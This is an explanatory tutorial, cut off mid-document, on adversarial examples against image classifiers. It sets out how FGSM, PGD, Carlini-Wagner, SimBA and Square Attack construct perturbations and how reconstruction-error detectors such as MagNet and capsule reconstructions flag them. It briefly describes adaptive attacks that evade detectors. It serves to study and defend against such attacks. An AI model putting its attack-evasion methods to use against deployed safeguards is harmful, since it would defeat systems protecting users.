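# Detecting adversarial examples by layer-wise reconstruction error in convolutional networks, and why attacks leave different traces

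## What is an adversarial example, and what does a detector measure?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In image recognition the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels just enough for the network to label them all "ostrich".

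The pattern of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

A detector runs beside the classifier and gives each input a score, and the operator rejects inputs whose score is too high. One family of detectors computes the score from the outputs of the classifier's individual layers. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) proposes one called Layer Regression. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another. Its peer-reviewed version is heavily revised and differs from the 2025 preprint on key claims.

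### One image, layer by layer

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. We can follow an image through ResNet-110, the classifier Yun and colleagues use for their main CIFAR-10 experiments in the revised version of their paper. It has 110 layers and belongs to ResNet, a family of convolutional networks in which each short block of layers adds its result to its input.

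The first layer is a convolution. A filter, here a grid of weights three pixels wide and three high, slides across the image. At each position the layer multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. A filter whose weights are positive on one side and negative on the other gives large values along edges and values near zero on blank sky. Each filter produces one map of such values, and the first layer of ResNet-110 has 16 filters, hence 16 maps of 32 by 32. The network then applies a simple non-linear step, the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write such a layer compactly as

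$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i \cdot F^{i-1}(x) + b^i),$$

where $F^{i-1}(x)$ is the previous layer's output, $A^i$ holds the weights and $b^i$ is a list of constants. A convolution is the case in which $A^i$ repeats the same few weights at every position.

A layer's activation is the array of numbers it outputs for a given input. Later layers apply the same operations to the maps of earlier ones, so their values depend on larger patches of the image and on more complicated patterns. The maps also become smaller and more numerous. ResNet-110 goes from 16 maps of 32 by 32 to 32 maps of 16 by 16, and then to 64 maps of 8 by 8. Pooling then averages each 8-by-8 map into a single number, which leaves 64 numbers for the whole image. These numbers are the activation of the last hidden layer, often called the embedding or feature vector.

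One more set of weights turns the 64 numbers into ten logits, the network's final scores for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. With only three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so an attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's logit.

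Papers in this literature also often use the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets and the DenseNet architecture. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of full-sized photographs, usually divided into 1,000 classes. DenseNet is a convolutional architecture in which each layer takes as input the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Yun and colleagues use one version, DenseNet-121, on ImageNet.

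### How small is a small change?

A clean input $x$ is one that no attacker has changed, and $x'$ is an altered version of it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call $x'$ a valid adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$ and the model misclassifies it. Many papers also require that the model classify $x$ correctly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has picked.

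The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

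An L2 budget limits the combined change across all values in the image. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can move every value in a CIFAR image by just under three steps, or put the whole change into one value and move it by 153. L2 and L-infinity budgets are therefore not interchangeable, and detection figures at different budgets are not directly comparable. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison of the revised *A Few Large Shifts*, for instance, the FGSM attack has an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 steps, while PGD has 0.02, or about five.

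A norm only roughly measures whether two images look the same to a person. Carlini and colleagues call norm bounds highly limited, because a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They still defend the bounds as a well-defined minimum, because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Ordinary networks fail even against these tiny changes. In the revised version of their paper, Yun and colleagues report that their undefended ResNet-110 classifies 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under PGD at 8/255.

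### Why reject an input?

The more ambitious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. This gives some protection but lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured an error of 8.3% on clean images after normal training, against 16.6% to 19.4% after adversarial training. The protection was also narrow, as networks trained against L-infinity perturbations had error rates of about 98% against the study's L2 perturbations.

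Rejection is less demanding because the classifier stays unchanged and the detector only has to separate clean inputs from altered ones. Mumcu and Yilmaz consider this the more practical and tractable aim. It suits settings where refusing an input does little harm, for example because a person can look at the image or the camera can take another, but it is less suitable for a moving car.

Detection may not be much easier than classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the altered image, the new classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for an input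 that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because the original clean image is within range and a robust detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where by assumption the detector accepts only correctly labelled inputs.

Nobody could run that search on a real network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which their inventors had never suggested. The theorem only covers detectors that work against every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't limit how well a detector can do against attackers who are not trying to evade it.

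### What the attacker knows

In the weaker of two attack settings, the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights, but does not know that a detector is present. The attacker tries only to cause a wrong label, and any trace the attack leaves inside the network is accidental. In the stronger setting, called an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the detector and searches for a perturbation that causes a wrong label while keeping the detector's score low.

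The term "limited knowledge" refers to different attackers in different papers. Yun and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper, use it for an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner call that attacker "zero-knowledge" and use "limited-knowledge" for one who knows the detection scheme but does not have the trained detector. Both papers use "perfect knowledge" for the attacker who has everything.

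Security engineers normally assume an informed attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues therefore call success against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum", which seems right for a security claim. The unaware attacker is still useful for studying what ordinary attacks do to a network's layers when they are not designed to hide those effects.

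### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Turning a detector's score into a decision requires a threshold. Suppose five clean images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and five adversarial ones score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. If the detector flags everything above 4.5, it catches all five adversarial images, a true-positive rate of 100%, but also flags the clean image that scored 9. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, is then 20%. Raising the threshold to 9.5 eliminates the false positive but misses four of the five adversarial images.

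The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the FPR as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 84%. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

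AUC spares researchers the choice of a threshold, which is why so many papers report it. It also gives equal weight to parts of the curve that no operator would use, such as those where the detector rejects half of all clean images. Consider two invented detectors, each tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images:

| Detector | How the scores fall | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
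| A | 20 clean images score above every adversarial image; the other 980 score below them all | 98% | 0% |
| B | 20 adversarial images score below every clean image; the other 980 score above them all | 98% | 98% |

An FPR of 1% allows ten false alarms. Detector A scores at least ten odd clean images above every adversarial image, so it detects no adversarial images at that FPR.

Real detectors are rarely so extreme, but they show the same gap. In the revised *A Few Large Shifts*, the combined detector catches 57.67% of FGSM images at 8/255 when the FPR is 1%, 86.79% when it is 5% and 95.42% when it is 10%. Joining all seven operating points that Yun and colleagues list for this test with straight lines gives an AUC of roughly 97%, yet the detector misses about two attacks in five at 1% FPR. (Their headline AUC for FGSM, 99.85%, is for the larger budget of 0.05.) False alarms also reduce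 ordinary accuracy. In the same test, the system accepts and correctly labels 91.77% of clean images at 1% FPR and 84.60% at 10%, compared with 92.49% labelled correctly with no detector.

How much FPR is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If ten images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with those figures at 1% FPR raises about 100 false alarms to catch about six attacks. For anti-virus software, *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) puts the tolerable rate at around one in 10,000 or lower, on the word of practitioners. Stutz and colleagues left AUC out of their evaluation for this reason and fixed the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. (They count clean images as the positives, so their "99% true-positive rate" is a 1% FPR in the usage here.)

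Setting such a threshold requires only clean images. The operator scores a batch of clean images not used to build the detector, sorts the scores and picks a cut-off near the top. Under the rule in the revised *A Few Large Shifts*, the cut-off for 1,000 images and a target FPR of 1% is the 991st smallest score. This keeps the FPR at or below 1% on average over such batches, as long as future clean images come from the same source.

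### Activations that fit together

Choosing what the score should measure is difficult because the detector has only the suspect image. If the clean original were also available, one could compare the two directly and would not need a detector.

Layer-wise detectors compare the activations of a network's layers. On clean images, certain textures and outlines in the early layers tend to accompany certain patterns in the late ones. A small auxiliary model trained only on clean images can learn to predict one layer's activation from another's, or to reconstruct it. An adversarial input starts with a tiny change but ends up in a different class, so the change must grow somewhere in the network. Mumcu and Yilmaz reason that the late layers will therefore change much more than the early ones, making a prediction of late from early inaccurate. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between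 the predicted and actual activations, and a large error suggests that the input may be adversarial.

The network computes each layer from the previous one using the same fixed operations for every image, so even an adversarial input produces activations consistent with the network's weights. The auxiliary model learns only an approximate relationship between layers, which holds for the kinds of activations that clean images produce. An adversarial input may produce activations for which this relationship fails. An unusual clean photograph can do the same, and the detector will then flag it by mistake.

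## How do FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Square Attack construct their perturbations?

An attack on an image classifier must choose which pixel values to change, in which direction and by how much. Gradient-based attacks use the network's derivatives to choose. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training, can also compute how much any output would change if a given colour value rose slightly. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. Query-based attacks have no access to the gradient, so they try changes and keep the ones that move the network's scores toward a wrong classification.

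FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner date from 2014 to 2017, but researchers still test detectors on them. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), for example, uses all three to test a detector that monitors a chip's power consumption.

A toy classifier with three inputs makes the attacks easy to compare. Its score is linear:

$$w \cdot x = 3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3.$$

The classifier predicts "truck" when the score is positive and "airplane" when it is negative. Inputs that score zero form the decision boundary. The input $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6)$ scores 0.4, so an attacker who wants "airplane" has to lower the score by more than 0.4. The counterpart of this score in a real network is the logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The toy score's gradient is $w = (3, -1, 0.5)$ everywhere, whereas a real network's gradient varies with the input.

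### FGSM: one signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It tries to raise the loss $J$ that training keeps low. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the altered image is

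$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the full $\epsilon$ and the perturbation's L-infinity size is $\epsilon$. FGSM takes one step and returns the result, whether or not the label has changed.

In the toy example, raising the loss means lowering the score. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM lowers $x_1$, raises $x_2$ and lowers $x_3$, which gives $(0.1, 0.6, 0.5)$. The score falls by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, to −0.05, and the answer changes to "airplane". The L2 size of the change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3}$, or 0.173.

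No other change within the L-infinity budget lowers a linear score more, because the budget limits each input separately and this change uses the full $\epsilon$ on every one. The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, here 0.1 × 3 × 1.5. With 3,072 inputs and the same average weight, it would fall by about 461. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why changes too faint to see can have large effects. Many tiny changes all push the score in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same strength pushes it up about as often as down, so the effects mostly cancel.

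Researchers disagree about how well this carries over to real networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it follows one linear formula within each small region of inputs and switches to another at the region's edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, reports that the target class's logit changes almost linearly on the way from a clean image to an adversarial one (a correlation above 0.9). Both findings can be true, since the logit's slope can change many times along the way while the logit still rises fairly steadily.

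A single FGSM step is often enough to fool a network. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits and made one network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. But a single step relies on the gradient at the clean image, which may not predict how the loss changes further away. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large $\epsilon$.

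### PGD: many steps inside a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as an attempt to find the highest loss anywhere within the budget. Their update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

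where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, projection just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. Under an L2 budget it shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and the steps usually follow the gradient itself instead of its signs.

PGD starts at a random point within the perturbation budget and runs for a fixed number of steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with 7 or 20 updates of size 2. The extra updates lower accuracy further on networks that resist attack. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

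On the toy score, suppose PGD starts at $x$ itself with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The score drops from 0.40 to 0.22 and then to 0.04. A third step would move each value 0.12 from its original, so the projection clips the change to 0.1 and the score becomes −0.05, where it stays on further steps. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient is the same at every step.

PGD can also keep raising the loss long after the network has switched to a wrong class, because the cross-entropy grows as the probability of the correct class falls. It is 0.69 when that probability is 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss climbs steadily and then levels off. From 100,000 random starts around the same image, the final losses were all similar, but the perturbations were almost unrelated. They were about as far apart as random points within the budget,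 and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees.

An earlier attack, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), uses the same repeated signed steps and clipping but starts from the clean image. It comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when captured by a phone camera. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), FGSM's perturbations still worked through the camera, but those of the iterative methods did not.

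### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for damage. Other attacks fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest L2 path to the boundary as

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

In the example, $\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, so $r$ is about $(-0.117, 0.039, -0.020)$, with a length of 0.125. Minimizing the L2 length puts the largest change on the input with the largest weight, so the first coordinate accounts for 88% of the squared length. This perturbation is shorter than FGSM's, which has a length of 0.173, but it exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1 because the first coordinate moves by 0.117.

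DeepFool applies this formula to real networks. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation and repeats. It stops when the class changes, then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image is across the boundary. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its perturbations were typically about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

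The Carlini-Wagner attack searches more thoroughly. For a target class $t$, its L2 version looks for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival, and becomes negative once the target leads. When the lead reaches $\kappa$, the second term stops falling. From then on only the size term can improve, and it pulls the image back towards the clean one.

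Carlini and Wagner set the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 0 for their main attacks, which leaves the image on the boundary or barely past it. With $\kappa = 5$, the target class would have to be at least 148 times as probable as any other, since a logit lead of 5 means a probability ratio of $e^5$.

In the toy example, the target "airplane" trails by an amount equal to the score. Minimizing the sum moves the input by $\frac{c}{2}w$ in the direction that lowers the score, stopping if the score reaches $-\kappa$. With $c = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0$, the score falls only to 0.14, so the attack fails. It succeeds once $c$ reaches 0.078, where the change has length 0.125, as before. Increasing $c$ further doesn't alter the change, but setting $\kappa$ to 0.4 doubles its length to 0.25.

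On a real network, the result depends on $c$, so the attack uses binary search to find a small value that works. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their objective, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. The attack continues after its first success because a closer adversarial example may exist. To keep colour values valid, it optimises a new variable $u$ and sets $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh u + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

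The attack also benefits from using logits rather than probabilities, which are almost flat around a confidently classified image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope for the cross-entropy objective about 500,000 times greater at the nearest adversarial example than at the clean image, so no single $c$ can balance perturbation size against success at both points.

Carlini-Wagner also has L-infinity and L0 versions. The L-infinity version penalizes every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold each round. The L0 version tries to alter as few pixels as possible by running the L2 attack repeatedly and freezing the pixel that contributes least after each run.

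### SimBA and Square Attack: searching by score alone

An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores has to find good directions by trial and error. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the simplest methods, SimBA. The attack picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a small step in that direction and checks whether the correct class's probability falls. If it doesn't, the attack tries subtracting the step instead. It keeps whichever change helps, drops the direction if neither does, and stops when the label changes. The directions can be single colour values or smooth, low-frequency waves across the image. Because they are all at right angles to each other, the L2 size after $T$ steps of length $\epsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{T}\epsilon$.

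On the toy input, with steps of 0.1, such a search might go as follows:

| Query | Change tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.40 | starting point |
| 2 | raise $x_3$ | 0.45 | reject |
| 3 | lower $x_3$ | 0.35 | keep |
| 4 | raise $x_2$ | 0.25 | keep |
| 5 | raise $x_1$ | 0.55 | reject |
| 6 | lower $x_1$ | −0.05 | keep and stop |

After six queries, the attack reaches the same point that FGSM found with one gradient. Moving one value at a time is slow when there are thousands of inputs and most of them hardly affect the score. The median SimBA attack on ImageNet took 944 queries when it changed single colour values and 582 when it used waves.

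Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels at once. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it to minimize the logit margin under either an L-infinity or an L2 budget. The L-infinity version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$ at random. It then repeats a short loop:

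1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, choose at random whether the whole square goes to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ relative to the clean image, clipping at black and white.
3. Query the network and keep the change only if the margin falls.

The loop ends when the label changes or the queries run out. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If they start at 5% of the image's area, as in the ImageNet experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the first squares on a CIFAR image are seven pixels wide. With a maximum of 10,000 iterations, they would shrink to single pixels by the 2,000th.

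In the toy example, a "square" is a single input, and the search moves between the eight corners of the budget, where each input is 0.1 above or below its original value. Only one corner has a negative score. Suppose the random start raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lowers $x_3$, for a score of 0.55. Raising $x_3$ gives 0.65, so the search rejects that change. Lowering $x_1$ instead gives −0.05, and the search stops.

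The square shape suits the way convolutional networks process an image. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer responds most strongly to a change that fills its whole window. Sixteen changed pixels in a 4-by-4 square fill four such windows, while the same number in a 2-by-8 strip fill none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to one fills the most windows. In their experiments on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares of uniform sign and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone changed the label in at least half of the successful attacks.

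The L2 version of Square Attack must keep the perturbation's L2 norm at $\epsilon$. At each step it erases the change in one random window and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign in another. With an L2 budget of 5 on the same ResNet-50, it failed on 0.7% of images, compared with 12.7% for SimBA's wave version.

### AutoAttack: four attacks in one test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack because many defences had looked strong only against a badly tuned attack. It has four components, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients:

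- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure on a rescaled logit margin, so that a defence can't weaken the attack just by multiplying all its logits.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and returns points on or very near the boundary.

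The fourth attack in AutoAttack is Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients. Combining different attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and none under targeted APGD-DLR. FAB did not reduce another defence's accuracy, but Square Attack cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%, further than any of the gradient-based attacks did. AutoAttack is an awkward label for studying the traces that attacks leave, because its images can come from methods that work quite differently.

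### Shape, size and stopping point

The four main attacks produce perturbations that differ in their pattern across the image, their overall size, and how far they move the input past the decision boundary. All three properties affect what a detector can pick up. The table gives perturbation sizes for a CIFAR image, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that have one.

| Attack | Pattern | L2 size | Where it ends |
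|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | every value at the full budget, signs set by the gradient | 1.74 | wherever one step leads |
| PGD | any value may move, up to the budget | up to 1.74 | high loss, usually well past the boundary |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2, $\kappa = 0$) | larger changes where the margin is most sensitive | 0.33 on average | on the boundary or just past it |
| Square Attack (L-infinity) | stripes and uniform blocks at the full budget | 1.74 | the first point found past the boundary |

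The 1.74 figure is $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, which is slightly too high for images with many values near black or white. It rises to 2.8 at the budget of 0.05 that Yun and colleagues use for FGSM in the revised version of their paper. Carlini and Wagner measured the 0.33 on their own CIFAR network with randomly chosen target classes. A detector that catches FGSM but misses Carlini-Wagner may be responding only to the size of the perturbation, which is several times larger for FGSM.

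The size of a perturbation doesn't determine how far it moves an image past the decision boundary. Square Attack uses nearly its whole budget from the first query but stops as soon as the label changes, so a large perturbation can leave the top two logits almost tied. Carlini-Wagner reaches a similar near-tie with a small perturbation. Small changes can easily reverse these results. Rounding colour values to integers can undo a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner adjust single pixels afterwards to restore the wrong label. Croce and Hein leave out the FAB attack when they test classifiers with a random component, because a slight variation in the classifier is likely to reverse the change of label. PGD's images are usually assigned to a wrong class by a clear margin, so their labels are less easily reversed.

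The first layers of a convolutional network combine neighbouring pixels, so the spatial pattern of a perturbation matters as well as its size. Uniform blocks and fine gradient-based noise of equal L2 size may affect those layers differently, which is one possible reason why different attacks disturb different layers.

An attack's name doesn't always determine these properties. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, the rows marked "CW" come from PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and a fixed L-infinity budget. This attack doesn't minimize the perturbation. A second variant, "CW+", sets $\kappa$ to 50 to target a large margin beyond the decision boundary. Detection rates for "Carlini-Wagner" in two papers are comparable only if the norm, the confidence parameter and the search method match.

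## How does an autoencoder on a hidden layer reveal an adversarial input?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow bottleneck. Its encoder $E$ compresses an input $a$ into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from that code. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

$$\lVert a - D(E(a)) \rVert_2^2.$$

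Training on clean data makes this error small for clean inputs. The code is too short to describe every possible input, so it comes to describe the ways clean inputs usually differ from one another. If an input is unusual in some other way, the copy lacks the unusual part and the error rises. In a detector, $a$ can be the image or the activation of a hidden layer.

The approach relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, since almost any random choice of 3,072 colour values looks like static. Detectors of this kind assume that an attack pushes an image, or at least its activations, off the surface.

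### A layer with two outputs

Suppose a layer has only two outputs and clean images always make them equal, so clean activations lie on the line $y = x$. One number is enough to describe a point on this line, so the encoder can average the two outputs and the decoder can output that average for both values.

| Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), clean | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
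| (2.6, 1.4) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0.72 |
| (2.6, 2.6) | 2.6 | (2.6, 2.6) | 0 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

An attack that moves the activation from (2, 2) to (2.6, 1.4) takes it off the line. The error is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, the squared distance to the nearest point on the line. An attack that moves it to (2.6, 2.6) changes the activation by just as much, but along the line, so the error stays at zero. The error is also zero at (100, 100), even if no clean image has produced an activation near it.

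Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use the same diagonal line to make this point. They prove that any linear autoencoder has zero error on some inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data. ReLU autoencoders can behave the same way, because beyond the edge of the training data no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then found an image that resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. The problem appeared in only some training runs, which can't be identified from clean data alone. A large error is therefore good evidence that an input is unusual, but a small one is much weaker evidence that it is clean.

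Real activations scatter around a manifold instead of lying exactly on it. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the error measures in this case. They studied autoencoders that learn to restore clean data after someone has added Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the probability density of clean data, the best possible reconstruction is approximately

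$$a + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(a).$$

The autoencoder moves its input in the direction in which the density of clean data rises fastest, and it moves the input further where the log-density is steeper. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 along a line and 0.1 across it. For a Gaussian, the slope of the log-density is the distance from the centre divided by the variance, so at equal distances it is 100 times steeper across the line than along it. A step off the line therefore produces 10,000 times the squared error of an equally long step along it.

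The formula also means that the error depends on how steep the density is, not directly on how rare the input is. The slope is zero at the top of a peak, but *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, points out that it can also be zero at a low point between peaks. Bouman and Heskes found such a case with an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s. A blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

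### Reconstructing the image itself

Early detectors applied autoencoders to the pixels. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders on clean images and rejected any image with a large reconstruction error. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this works only when the perturbation is large. MagNet therefore has another detector, which compares the classifier's class probabilities for the image with those for its reconstruction.

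Small perturbations are hard to detect from reconstruction error at the pixel level. As a rough example, suppose an autoencoder misses each of the 3,072 values in a clean CIFAR image by 0.05, for a total squared error of 7.68. If it removes an attacker's perturbation completely, and the perturbation is unrelated to the autoencoder's existing mistakes, the error grows by about the perturbation's squared length. That is 3.0 for an attack that changes every value by 8/255, but only 0.11, or 1.4% of the original error, for a Carlini-Wagner perturbation of length 0.33. An increase of 1.4% would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean images.

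*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) describes a detector whose reconstruction error depends on the wrong label instead of the size of the perturbation. It uses a capsule network, which groups its units into capsules. Each top-level capsule represents one class and outputs a vector that describes the particular example, including its pose. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's capsule alone. If an attack makes the classifier label a 4 as a 9, the reconstruction is likely to resemble a 9 and so differ from the input image by far more than the attacker's perturbation.

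In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues extended the method to ordinary convolutional networks by dividing the last hidden layer into one group of units per class. They set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and counted the attacks that both fooled the classifier and went undetected. On MNIST's handwritten digits, no untargeted PGD attacks did both, but 28% of Carlini-Wagner attacks did. When the reconstruction used the whole hidden layer instead of the predicted class's group, the Carlini-Wagner share rose to 63%, so much of the benefit came from conditioning on the predicted class.

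The method did much worse on colour photographs. With a budget of 0.1, Qin and colleagues' detector missed 24% of untargeted PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, but 89% on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They attribute the weakness on SVHN to pixel distance, which measures visual similarity poorly in colour images. They also expected trouble with datasets such as ImageNet, because a description of the main object isn't enough to rebuild the background. Even on MNIST, a version of PGD designed to also lower the reconstruction error escaped detection on 88% of images.

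### An autoencoder for each block of layers

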